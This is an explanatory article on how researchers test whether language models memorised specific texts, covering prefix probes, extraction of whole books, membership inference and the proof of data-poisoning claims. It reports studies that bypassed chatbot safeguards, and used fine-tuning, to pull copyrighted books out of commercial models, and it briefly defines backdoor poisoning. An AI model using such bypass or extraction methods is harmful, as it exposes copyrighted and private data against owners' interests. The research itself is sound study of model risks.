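# How to tell whether an AI model has memorised proprietary data, and how claims of data poisoning are tested

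## What does it mean for a model to have memorised a document?

A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, called the training corpus, much of which comes from the web. Outsiders often do not know what a commercial developer's corpus contains, which has led to two kinds of dispute. Owners of books, news archives and confidential files suspect that a developer trained a model on their material and that the model can still reproduce it. Other people allege that somebody deliberately placed text in a corpus to corrupt or improve a model. Many disputes of the first kind have reached the courts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative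 AI, most of them about training.

### How a model comes to hold text

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. Sampling can therefore produce different answers to the same prompt even when the model hasn't changed. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

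The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. During training the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. The quantity that falls as this goes on is the loss, which measures how surprising the model finds a text. For a passage of n tokens:

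loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. To get the probability of the whole passage, one multiplies the p's together, and small differences in loss then become huge. If a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 and the whole passage comes out roughly once in 200 attempts. At 0.1 per token the loss is 2.3, and the chance of the passage is one in 10^50.

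Nobody can look at a model's weights and identify where a given document is stored. Lemley and Cooper stress that developers typically lack this knowledge too and are not hiding it. Tests for memorisation therefore mostly examine the model's behaviour.

Training happens in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the whole corpus. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe it, pretraining ran over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training turned the result into an assistant, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. ("Midtraining" has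 no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, and developers use the word loosely.)

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless those examples recur, so they are more likely to memorise text seen late. Models also seldom memorise passages that the corpus rarely repeats.

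### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

The clearest definitions come from a law review essay by a computer scientist and a lawyer, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*. A model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from it, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation is the model's output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user set out to get it. Memorisation is thus a property of the model, fixed in training, and the other two are events that may or may not follow. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare Google Books, which holds scans of complete books but permanently withholds some pages from its search previews: those pages are in the database although no search will show them. (Whether a model that has memorised a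 work is legally a copy of it is a separate matter, on which a German and an English court have disagreed.)

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles almost word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that this is memorisation because the text that came back was not in the prompt, and because there are many texts that no prompt will draw out of a given model. The objection is that the prompt, rather than the model, is responsible for the output. OpenAI called such prompting misuse, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that anyone who measures a toothpick in the right units can read the newspaper off it. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that a program that merely echoes its prompt can output any article without having memorised it, but they argue that the *Times* examples are different.

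That last point is weaker for short texts than for long ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer search for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. He made the remark in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The search found a 22-token prompt that worked, which reused some words from the 23-token remark. For this reason, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call it extraction, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

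A developer can train a model on a text without the model memorising it. Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* was in Books3, a collection of books that Meta included in the training data for its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues tested the whole novel in overlapping windows, giving Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens at a time and computing the probability of the next 50. They did the same with a Finder novel from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen. Only one window of *Killer Instinct* scored higher than the highest-scoring window of the new book's own prose. By the same method, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, also in Books3, counted as memorised. A different prompt might still bring out more of *Killer Instinct*, since failing to find memorisation doesn't quite prove its absence, but for practical purposes the model kept no recoverable copy of the novel.

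A chatbot can also quote a text that its developer never trained on. Many products use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and add them to the model's input. OpenAI runs one web crawler for ChatGPT's search features and another for material that may go into training, and a website can allow the first while blocking the second. ChatGPT might then quote an article published this morning, even though its model's training ended months ago. A verbatim quotation from a chatbot with web access is therefore very poor evidence, on its own, of what the model was trained on.

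Researchers do not agree on one definition of memorisation. Xiong and colleagues list nine. The most common in practice, discoverable memorisation, gives the model the opening of a training passage and asks whether it continues exactly as the original did. Looser versions accept paraphrase or a few changed words. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) goes further, matching texts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and arrives at far higher rates than string matching would suggest. Counterfactual memorisation asks what difference the text made. In the form that *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates:

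mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

This is the most direct definition and the most expensive, because somebody has to train the second set of models.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to comparable text from outside the corpus. They call it *extractably* memorised only if the model can also be made to produce it in a realistic number of attempts. They criticise researchers who count matches so short that any fluent model would produce them, and others who conclude that reproduction proves nothing because models sometimes complete text they never saw. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 can easily meet the first condition, yet at a thousand attempts a second it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance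 of appearing. The owner of such a passage could therefore be right that the model has memorised it, even if the developer is also right that no user will ever see it.

### Four claims about one document

The second kind of dispute concerns data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines this as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. One variety, backdoor poisoning, plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Somebody who adds text to improve a model does the same thing technically, though without the malice the word "poisoning" suggests, and an investigator faces the same problem of proof.

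Suppose a company called Tarn Valve makes industrial valves and keeps a confidential 60-page service manual. The manual gives a tightening torque of 41 newton-metres for one bolt, while published handbooks give 35. A popular chatbot starts giving customers the figure 41. Tarn's lawyers suspect that the chatbot's developer trained on the manual, and that a contractor who left on bad terms planted it in the training data. They are making four claims.

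1. **The manual was in the corpus.** A search of the corpus could settle this. It would not show that the model retains any of the manual. One copy among trillions of tokens may well leave nothing that anyone can recover, as *Killer Instinct* illustrates.

2. **The model retains it.** If the model can continue page after page of the manual from a few opening words, with no retrieval switched on, it has memorised those pages, and the text must have been in the corpus. The *text*, though, need not have come from Tarn's file. A distributor might have pasted the same pages into a forum, and the model would look no different. Nor does retention show influence: the model might recite the manual to someone who types in its first line and still answer ordinary questions from the handbooks.

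3. **It changed what the model does.** Here the evidence would be the figure of 41, together with some reason to think the model would have answered 35 otherwise. Ideally that means a second model trained without the manual. This claim can be true where the second is false, because models very often pick up facts and styles without memorising the documents that contained them, as *FictionalQA* (2025) notes. It can also be false although the chatbot says 41, if the number came from a web search or from some other manufacturer's page.

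4. **Someone put it there deliberately.** The contractor did upload the manual to a public website. Perhaps he wanted crawlers to find it; perhaps he wanted to read it at home. The file is the same in both cases, and so is the model trained on it. Evidence of purpose has to come mostly from elsewhere, from messages, account records or the pattern of uploads. And a person can plant text with every intention of changing a model and fail, because the developer's filters threw the page away.

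Most overstated accusations in this field treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next. They usually infer the second claim from the first, or infer the fourth directly from an odd answer.

### How a test reaches a verdict

Tests for the first two claims mostly share a form. The tester begins with a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the test tries to rule out: in Tarn's case, that the manual was never in the corpus. The tester then computes a score for the manual, such as its loss, and asks how often documents that certainly were not in the corpus score as well. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a formula. With N such control documents,

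p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the manual) / (N + 1)

If Tarn finds 99 comparable manuals written after the model's training ended, and its own manual ranks above them all, then p is 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 controls. This is the chance that a manual not used in training would rank first, not the chance that the developer is innocent. It also depends on the controls being comparable. If they are newer, shorter or written in a different style, the test may be detecting those differences instead of memorisation.

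Judging a test requires both its false-positive rate, which is the share of unused texts that it wrongly flags as used, and its true-positive rate, which is the share of used texts that it correctly flags. Cooper and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad test, in which they told a chat model to repeat passages word for word. The model repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training corpus and 70.6% of 3,000 passages that it had never seen, so the high true-positive rate was not evidence of memorisation.

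Even a decent test can flag more files wrongly than correctly when an owner runs it on a large archive. Say Tarn checks 10,000 files, of which 100 were in the corpus, with a test that has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test will flag about 50 files correctly and about 99 wrongly.

Papers often summarise a test's performance as its AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random other text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0. For an accusation, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is a better figure, because tests with the same AUC can differ greatly on it. A test that identifies half of all training texts with certainty and guesses about every other text has an AUC of 0.75. So does a test that rules out half of all unused texts with certainty and guesses about every other text. At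 a false-positive rate of 1%, the first test catches about half of the training texts and the second catches 2%.

### What the tester can see

The possible tests depend on the tester's access to the model. Most data owners can only type prompts into a product and read the answers. The company may have added filters and retrieval that affect those answers, so a refusal to recite a document is weak evidence about what the weights contain. Some testers can also get the probabilities behind the answers, which lets them measure the model's loss on a document instead of waiting for it to reproduce a passage. NIST similarly distinguishes attackers who obtain a model's scores from those who see only its final decision.

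With open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download the weights and compute the exact probability of any passage, even one too improbable ever to appear in a chat. Access to the training corpus is the rarest kind. NIST calls a tester who knows little or nothing beyond the model's responses a black-box tester, and one who knows everything, including the training data, a white-box tester. Someone with the weights but not the corpus is therefore a grey-box tester, and has to infer whether the first of Tarn's four claims is true, whereas someone with the corpus could search it for the manual.

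## Can the model be made to reproduce the text?

The most direct test Tarn Valve can run is to give the chatbot the start of a page from the manual and see whether it continues with the rest. Anyone can check a match by comparing the two texts. If the chatbot doesn't reproduce the page, the result is much harder to interpret, because a model can have memorised text that the tester's prompts don't lead it to reproduce.

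### The prefix probe

In the standard version, the tester takes 100 tokens of the document and gives the model only the first 50, called the prefix. The model generates 50 more by greedy decoding, and the tester compares these with the remaining 50 from the document. If all of them match, the probe has succeeded on that passage. The tester then repeats the procedure further along the document.

This test suits a model that continues the text it receives. Chatbots have had further training to answer users, so one given half a page about tightening bolts may well reply with advice on bolts. Testers therefore add an instruction to continue the text, but the chatbot may refuse.

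Early researchers looked for any training text they could extract, rather than particular documents. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) briefly summarises this work. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out the samples that looked most like training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training text from various models, and found a way to bypass ChatGPT's conversational training so that it also produced such text.

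Al Sahili and colleagues ran the targeted version on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, using 1,000 passages that each occur only once in its training data. They generated 20 candidate continuations for each prefix and kept the most probable. With their best settings, this recovered the exact next 50 tokens about half the time. The passages come from a benchmark built for extraction research, so this is not the rate for one-off text in general.

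### From yes or no to a probability

The standard probe uses greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time, so the result is a plain yes or no. Many products sample their answers, however, and a passage that greedy decoding misses by one token might still appear after repeated requests. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes estimating how likely a passage is to appear within a given number of tries.

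As for any passage, the chance p of getting the exact continuation in one try is the product of its token probabilities, each taken given the prefix and all the right tokens before it. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n independent tries is one minus the chance that every try fails:

chance in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the continuation has 50 tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.98, then p is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and ten tries will produce the passage about 99% of the time. If it gives each of them 0.7, p is only about 2 in 100 million. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of tries needed for a chosen chance of success P:

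n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

It would take seven tries to have a 95% chance of getting the model to reproduce the first passage at least once, and about 170 million for the second. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate these figures without making that many requests. The tester feeds in the prefix and the true continuation together, reads off the probability of each token in the continuation, and multiplies those probabilities.

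Whether the model reproduces a text depends on how the system picks tokens. In the second example, each correct token has a probability of 0.7, which makes it the most likely token at every step, so greedy decoding would output the whole passage on the first attempt. A claim that a passage has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing therefore means little without the decoding rule.

### Whole books in open-weight models

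Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the probabilistic version to 200 books and 14 models. They tested each book in overlapping windows, as with *Killer Instinct*, starting a new 100-token window every ten characters. A passage counted as extracted if the model assigned its last 50 tokens a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They scored each book by its coverage, the share of its characters inside at least one extracted passage.

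Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, with coverage of about 96% for the first Harry Potter book and effectively 100% for George Orwell's *1984*. Yet the same model's extraction rate on random passages from Books3, the collection that contains both, was only about 0.6%. A developer could truthfully quote that average to an author even if the model had memorised the author's whole book. High coverage of one book also doesn't show that a model has memorised others in the same collection. Books3 includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data, but coverage of the novel stayed below 0.4% in every model at every threshold the researchers reported.

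Model size does not predict the result very well either. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B and 4% to 6% for similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

High coverage means that someone can extract a book in pieces by supplying 50 tokens of it at a time, but they would already need half the book. To test something closer to real copying, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*, and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They had picked this book and model as the extreme case, and most of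 the others they tested would not behave like this.

Two controls ran the same window over text that the models could not have memorised from Books3. The first tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could complete passages in only four small areas of the book, which contained famous quotations such as verses from the King James Bible. The second used novels from 2025, published after Llama's training had ended. In one of these, which yielded about 62,000 windows, the most probable continuation, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotes, had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. The threshold of one in a thousand is therefore extremely cautious.

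### Commercial chatbots

Llama 3.1 70B in this raw form has no refusals or filters to bypass. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or so from the start of a book and asked it to continue verbatim. If the answer matched the book closely enough, they repeatedly asked the model to go on, without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. The researchers first had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 usually took many more attempts than Claude.

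Long outputs rarely match a book perfectly, so researchers measured near-verbatim recall instead of requiring an exact match. This is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in long, almost exact passages, in the right order. Software finds runs of identical words in the output and the book, and joins runs that only a few words separate. It then discards every passage with fewer than 100 matching words, so a chatbot that recited ten scattered passages of 80 words each would score zero.

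These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Safeguards bypassed at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1's figure is low largely because it refused to continue after the first chapter. They extracted more of the text when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. Even 4.0% is about 3,200 words.

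Harry Potter is also an unusual book. The researchers chose most of their thirteen titles because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, yet most runs recovered 10% or less. All four models failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012, and with the control, a novel from July 2025. On *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and much of the right plot, but it scored zero because the wording was different. It had evidently learned a good deal about the book, but none of that output counts as extraction.

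### Fine-tuning that brings text back

Several developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model a little further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used this service to test whether a model that declines to recite a book has still memorised it. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write out full scenes from summaries, using only novels by Haruki Murakami. Then they gave the models summaries of scenes from 51 books by 32 other authors. None of the prompts contained a passage to continue, yet the models reproduced long stretches of those books verbatim, the longest over 460 words.

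The paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, counts every word in a matching run of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each scene. Many five-word runs are common in English, and books scored against output written for entirely different books averaged 11%. The average after training on Murakami was 48.5%, so the effect is real, but about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. A score of 90% on this measure is therefore a much weaker result than 90% near-verbatim recall. The best individual cases are still strong. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of over 50 words.

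The test books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models did not learn the text from copies there. The researchers also repeated the training with machine-written stories instead of Murakami. The models learned the same task, but matches rose only slightly and long verbatim runs almost vanished. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and surely in the original corpora, worked about as well as training on Murakami. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text memorised earlier. However, the comparison used only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, and machine-written stories differ from published novels in style as well as in whether the model has seen them before. The control is therefore good evidence that learning the task does not by itself explain the reproduction, but weaker evidence that real books reactivate memorised text.

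The clearest sign that the text was already in the model before fine-tuning comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after training it as an assistant. On the books tested, coverage reached 92% in the raw model and fell to between 10% and 25% in the assistant. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami brought coverage back to between 50% and 80%, so assistant training had mostly hidden the books rather than removed them.

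### Text that a model almost has

An exact-match probe treats a passage the model reproduces with one wrong token the same as a passage it has not memorised at all. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, propose counting the wrong tokens instead. At each position in a continuation of n tokens, they give the model the true text so far and check whether its top choice is the right next token. The number of misses is k, and a k of zero is verbatim memorisation.

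Their example is an identity number, 123 456 789. The model produces only zeros when asked to continue "Alice's ID is", so the number looks safe. But if someone supplies the first digit, the model gives the next five correctly and gets the seventh wrong. If they correct that digit too, it completes the number. Here k is 2 out of 9, because two of the nine digits had to be supplied. Somebody who had part of the number, or could guess well, would get the rest.

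Chen and Shokri report that around 90% of training sequences are in this intermediate state. In ordinary prose, a good model will rank many of the right tokens first without having seen the passage, so a low k alone cannot distinguish memory from predictability, and the 90% figure does not mean that the model has nearly memorised that share of its corpus. To address this, their extraction method compares the model with a reference model and favours tokens that are unusually probable under the first. It recovered some passages that greedy decoding misses, with up to two wrong tokens in a ten-token continuation. Ten tokens are enough to contain an account number, but too few to show that someone's manual was in the corpus.

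Further training can also serve as the test itself. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for reconstructing candidate texts from their openings. The method assumes that texts from the original training data should be easier to reconstruct. Because the reward depends on the true text, a successful reconstruction does not prove on its own that the text was in that data. The evidence is how much better the model reconstructs some candidates than others. The method requires the model's weights, which Tarn does not have.

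On scientific papers, the method separated those in Olmo 3's corpus from others with an AUC of 0.92, against 0.82 for sampling continuations and scoring the overlap. But the papers outside the corpus were all more recent, so the method may partly have detected their date. A book benchmark, on which it scored 0.78, has the same flaw. On a set of Wikipedia articles chosen to minimise date differences, its AUC dropped to 0.61. That was better than the other methods, most of which did no better than guessing, but it is far too low to support an accusation about a single document.

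### What a long match proves

The argument for treating long verbatim output as proof of memorisation is that it is very unlikely to occur by chance. A sentence can continue in so many ways that a model without the text would practically never produce the same hundred words in the same order. Measurements from the controls on unseen books support this. If retrieval is off, the text must therefore have been in the training corpus in some form, because the model has no other source for it.

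The argument weakens when the prompt gives too much away. If Tarn pastes in the first six rows of a table of bolt sizes and the model fills in the seventh, it may have worked out the row from the pattern. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying only the opening of each book. The risk was greater for Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, whose summaries kept the characters' names and the order of events and often repeated exact phrases. They therefore excluded matches that already appeared in the prompt. They also found almost no correlation between how much a summary gave away and how much text the model reproduced.

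Widely quoted passages can also be misleading evidence. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* contains famous lines that circulate all over the web, and the seven largest models that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two regions around those lines. These matches do not show that any developer had the novel. The equivalent for Tarn would be a safety warning that every valve maker prints.

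Even a long and obscure passage doesn't show which file the words came from. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to show that developers had trained on complete books rather than excerpts from web pages. They searched two large web corpora for the long passages that their models had produced, and about 90% of those over 150 words were missing. However, that search counted only exact matches. When they ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% were missing, which suggests that most of the long passages are on the open web. They also point out that 80 of their 81 books are in pirated collections. That makes training on complete copies likely, but the extracted text doesn't prove it.

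In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's ability to reproduce a passage shows that the passage was in its training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 150,000 training passages of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on what remained. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the share fell to about 1%.

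For each passage they traced that a model could still complete after deletion, the corpus still contained a near-duplicate with some small difference. Many of the completions that remained possible after the strictest deletion were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage by itself. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a small Olmo 2 model, reports that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages the model could complete. These results concern short completions by small models, and they do little to explain away a model's reproduction of 6,000 words of *Harry Potter*.

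A second experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues shows that searching a corpus can miss text that a model has learned to reproduce. They took a recent social media post and fine-tuned models on many garbled versions of it, each with about half of its tokens swapped for random ones. No version contained any long run of the original, yet even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the post verbatim. So a developer could search its corpus for Tarn's page, honestly report that it wasn't there, and still have a model that reproduces it. The model's output would show that the page's content reached the training data by some route, but not that the page itself was in the corpus. The same limit applies when investigators use such probes to look for planted poison or to test a model on stock phrases from state media.

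### Why a failed probe proves little

If the chatbot does not continue Tarn's manual, it may still have memorised the text. It may have refused, a filter may have cut off the answer, or it may need a longer prefix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues got coverage of about 12.5% for *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Settings also affect recall, which varied greatly with two repetition controls when Ahmed and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Harry Potter*. And if the model gets one digit of a torque value wrong near the start, an exact-match test records a failure even if everything after it would have been right.

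A tester who has the model's weights can check for memorised text much more effectively. For some books in Llama's corpus, coverage stayed low however long the prefix was. Such a result is decent evidence that the model kept no recoverable copy, but as *Killer Instinct* showed, it does not mean that the book was missing from the corpus.

Tarn can only type prompts, so its failed attempts are weaker evidence that the model has not memorised the manual. It should check its method by trying the same kind of prompts on a text that the model has very probably memorised, such as the opening chapters of *Frankenstein*. If the chatbot does not continue that text either, the test could not have detected memorisation of the manual.

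## Do a model's word probabilities reveal what it was trained on?

Training a model on a passage makes the passage's tokens slightly more probable, usually by far too little for the model to reproduce it. Membership inference tests for that small rise. In principle, it could detect training on a manual that no prompt gets the model to reproduce, so it is the natural next step for Tarn Valve after a failed probe. However, it usually requires the probability of every token in the manual, and Tarn can only type prompts. Tarn would probably need the developer's cooperation or a court's help to get those probabilities.

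### How the tests score a text

The simplest test computes the loss of the text and compares it with a threshold γ:

flag the text as used if loss(text) < γ

A good score may only mean that the text is easy to predict, as with Chen and Shokri's count of wrong tokens. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that try to adjust for how predictable the text is.

Min-K% does this by leaving out the easy tokens. It uses only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities:

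Min-K%(text) = average of −log p over the K% least probable tokens

In a ten-token sentence from the manual, eight routine tokens might have a probability of 0.9 each, while the other two, including the torque figure, have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02. The loss is then 0.78 and the Min-20% score is 3.45. If training on the manual had raised those two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.25 and the Min-20% score 0.80. The same two tokens cause both drops, but the loss falls by less because it also averages in the eight tokens that any model would have predicted.

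A more direct correction compares the suspect model with a reference model, a similar one whose developer did not use the disputed text:

reference ratio(text) = loss under the suspect model − loss under the reference model

One test subtracts a reference model's loss on a text from the suspect model's loss. A clearly negative result means that the suspect model predicts the text better than a comparable model does. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) compared five tests and found that this one performed best, but that choosing the reference model was largely trial and error. The reference model should be trained on similar data that does not include the text, which is difficult to arrange because developers tend to collect the same web pages. Another test divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, and a third subtracts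 the average loss on slightly altered copies.

Some variants need no probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives a model the opening of a document, samples many continuations, and measures how much of the real continuation appears in them as matching runs of words. This resembles the prefix probe, but partial overlap also counts as evidence. Tarn could run the test on the chatbot today. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, it reached an AUC of 0.64 against a version of GPT-3.5, which would be a modest success if the benchmark were sound.

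### Why the early results misled

WikiMIA takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its other texts from pages about events since the start of 2023. Any model trained between those dates could have been trained on the older pages but not the newer ones, so the labels are mostly right. But the two groups also differ in subject matter, and a test can separate them by detecting that difference.

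*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that Min-K% was distinguishing old pages from new ones on WikiMIA, rather than detecting training data. The study used the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on a public corpus called the Pile and set aside part of it as unused. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, but about 0.5, which is chance level, on used and unused Wikipedia pages from the Pile, which come from the same period. When the researchers replaced WikiMIA's training texts with equally old pages that Pythia had certainly not seen, the AUC was again about 0.7.

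Duan and colleagues ran their five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and no test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub. They suggest two reasons. The first is that pretraining typically uses each text about once, among a vast number of others, so any one text leaves little trace. The second is that texts left out of the training data often share wording with texts in it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia pages also occurred somewhere in the training data.

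In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple classifiers that used only the texts, without any output from the model. These classifiers did better than the best published test on all eight benchmarks they examined. On WikiMIA, the best published test identified 43.2% of training texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Checking whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier that used only which words appeared identified 94.7%.

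Narrowing the gap in time helps less than one might hope. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review, blamed much of the field's apparent success on how researchers had assembled their test sets. It compared scientific papers from the month before a corpus ended with papers from the month after, and its best test caught only 2.5% of the training papers at a 1% false-positive rate. Das and colleagues caught 2.7% on a similar set by looking for a few telltale words.

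*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities, and reports an average AUC of 0.85. Its benchmarks include WikiMIA and a similar collection of books, on both of which Das and colleagues had beaten the published tests without using a model. A model's internal activity surely reflects what a text is about, so the classifier may have learned to recognise recent topics. This makes the average hard to interpret, but it does not explain the whole result, because the benchmarks also include parts of the Pile, where dates are not the explanation.

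### The false-positive rate that nobody can measure

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that building better benchmarks would not help someone like Tarn, because a test that works on a research model has an unknown error rate on a closed commercial model.

Tarn would have to show that its test rarely accuses an innocent developer. The relevant false-positive rate is

chance that a model trained *without* the manual would still get flagged

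where the chance is over all the ways such a training run might have turned out. To estimate it, someone would have to train the chatbot's model again, many times, on everything except the manual. Outsiders do not know what "everything" was, and could not afford the training if they did. Tarn has one model, and all it can do is try other texts on it.

The share of control texts that a test flags can differ from its chance of wrongly flagging the disputed text, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Suppose that half of all models trained without the disputed text would, by luck, give it a loss of 0, and the other half a loss of 1, while every control text always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would never flag a control text, but it would wrongly flag the disputed text for half of those models.

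Ranking the disputed text among controls, using the p formula given earlier, avoids this difficulty, but only if it could just as well have been any of the controls. The obvious ways of finding such controls are all flawed.

**Texts written after the model's cutoff date** differ from older ones, for the reasons that made WikiMIA unreliable. Using texts from the few weeks before and after the cutoff reduces the difference, but the test then covers only documents from those weeks. The developer may have last collected that source a year before the cutoff, in which case the corpus would contain none of the documents tested, even if it contained hundreds of older ones. Stated cutoff dates are also unreliable, since OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data can be later than the official date.

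Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could compare the published text with unpublished drafts, but a model may give the two different probabilities even if it was trained on neither. Final versions are usually more polished than drafts, and a model may give them a higher probability because of that. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so that he might equally well have been Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, but on no excerpts from the novels, would still give the real text a lower loss than a version about Leo Osborne, because it has learned about Harry Potter from what other people wrote about him.

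This second fault matters less for a confidential manual than for a famous novel, because few people discuss Tarn's bolts. But the contractor's upload may have led mechanics to quote the figure of 41 newton-metres in forums. The model could then favour the final manual over the drafts even if its developer used neither.

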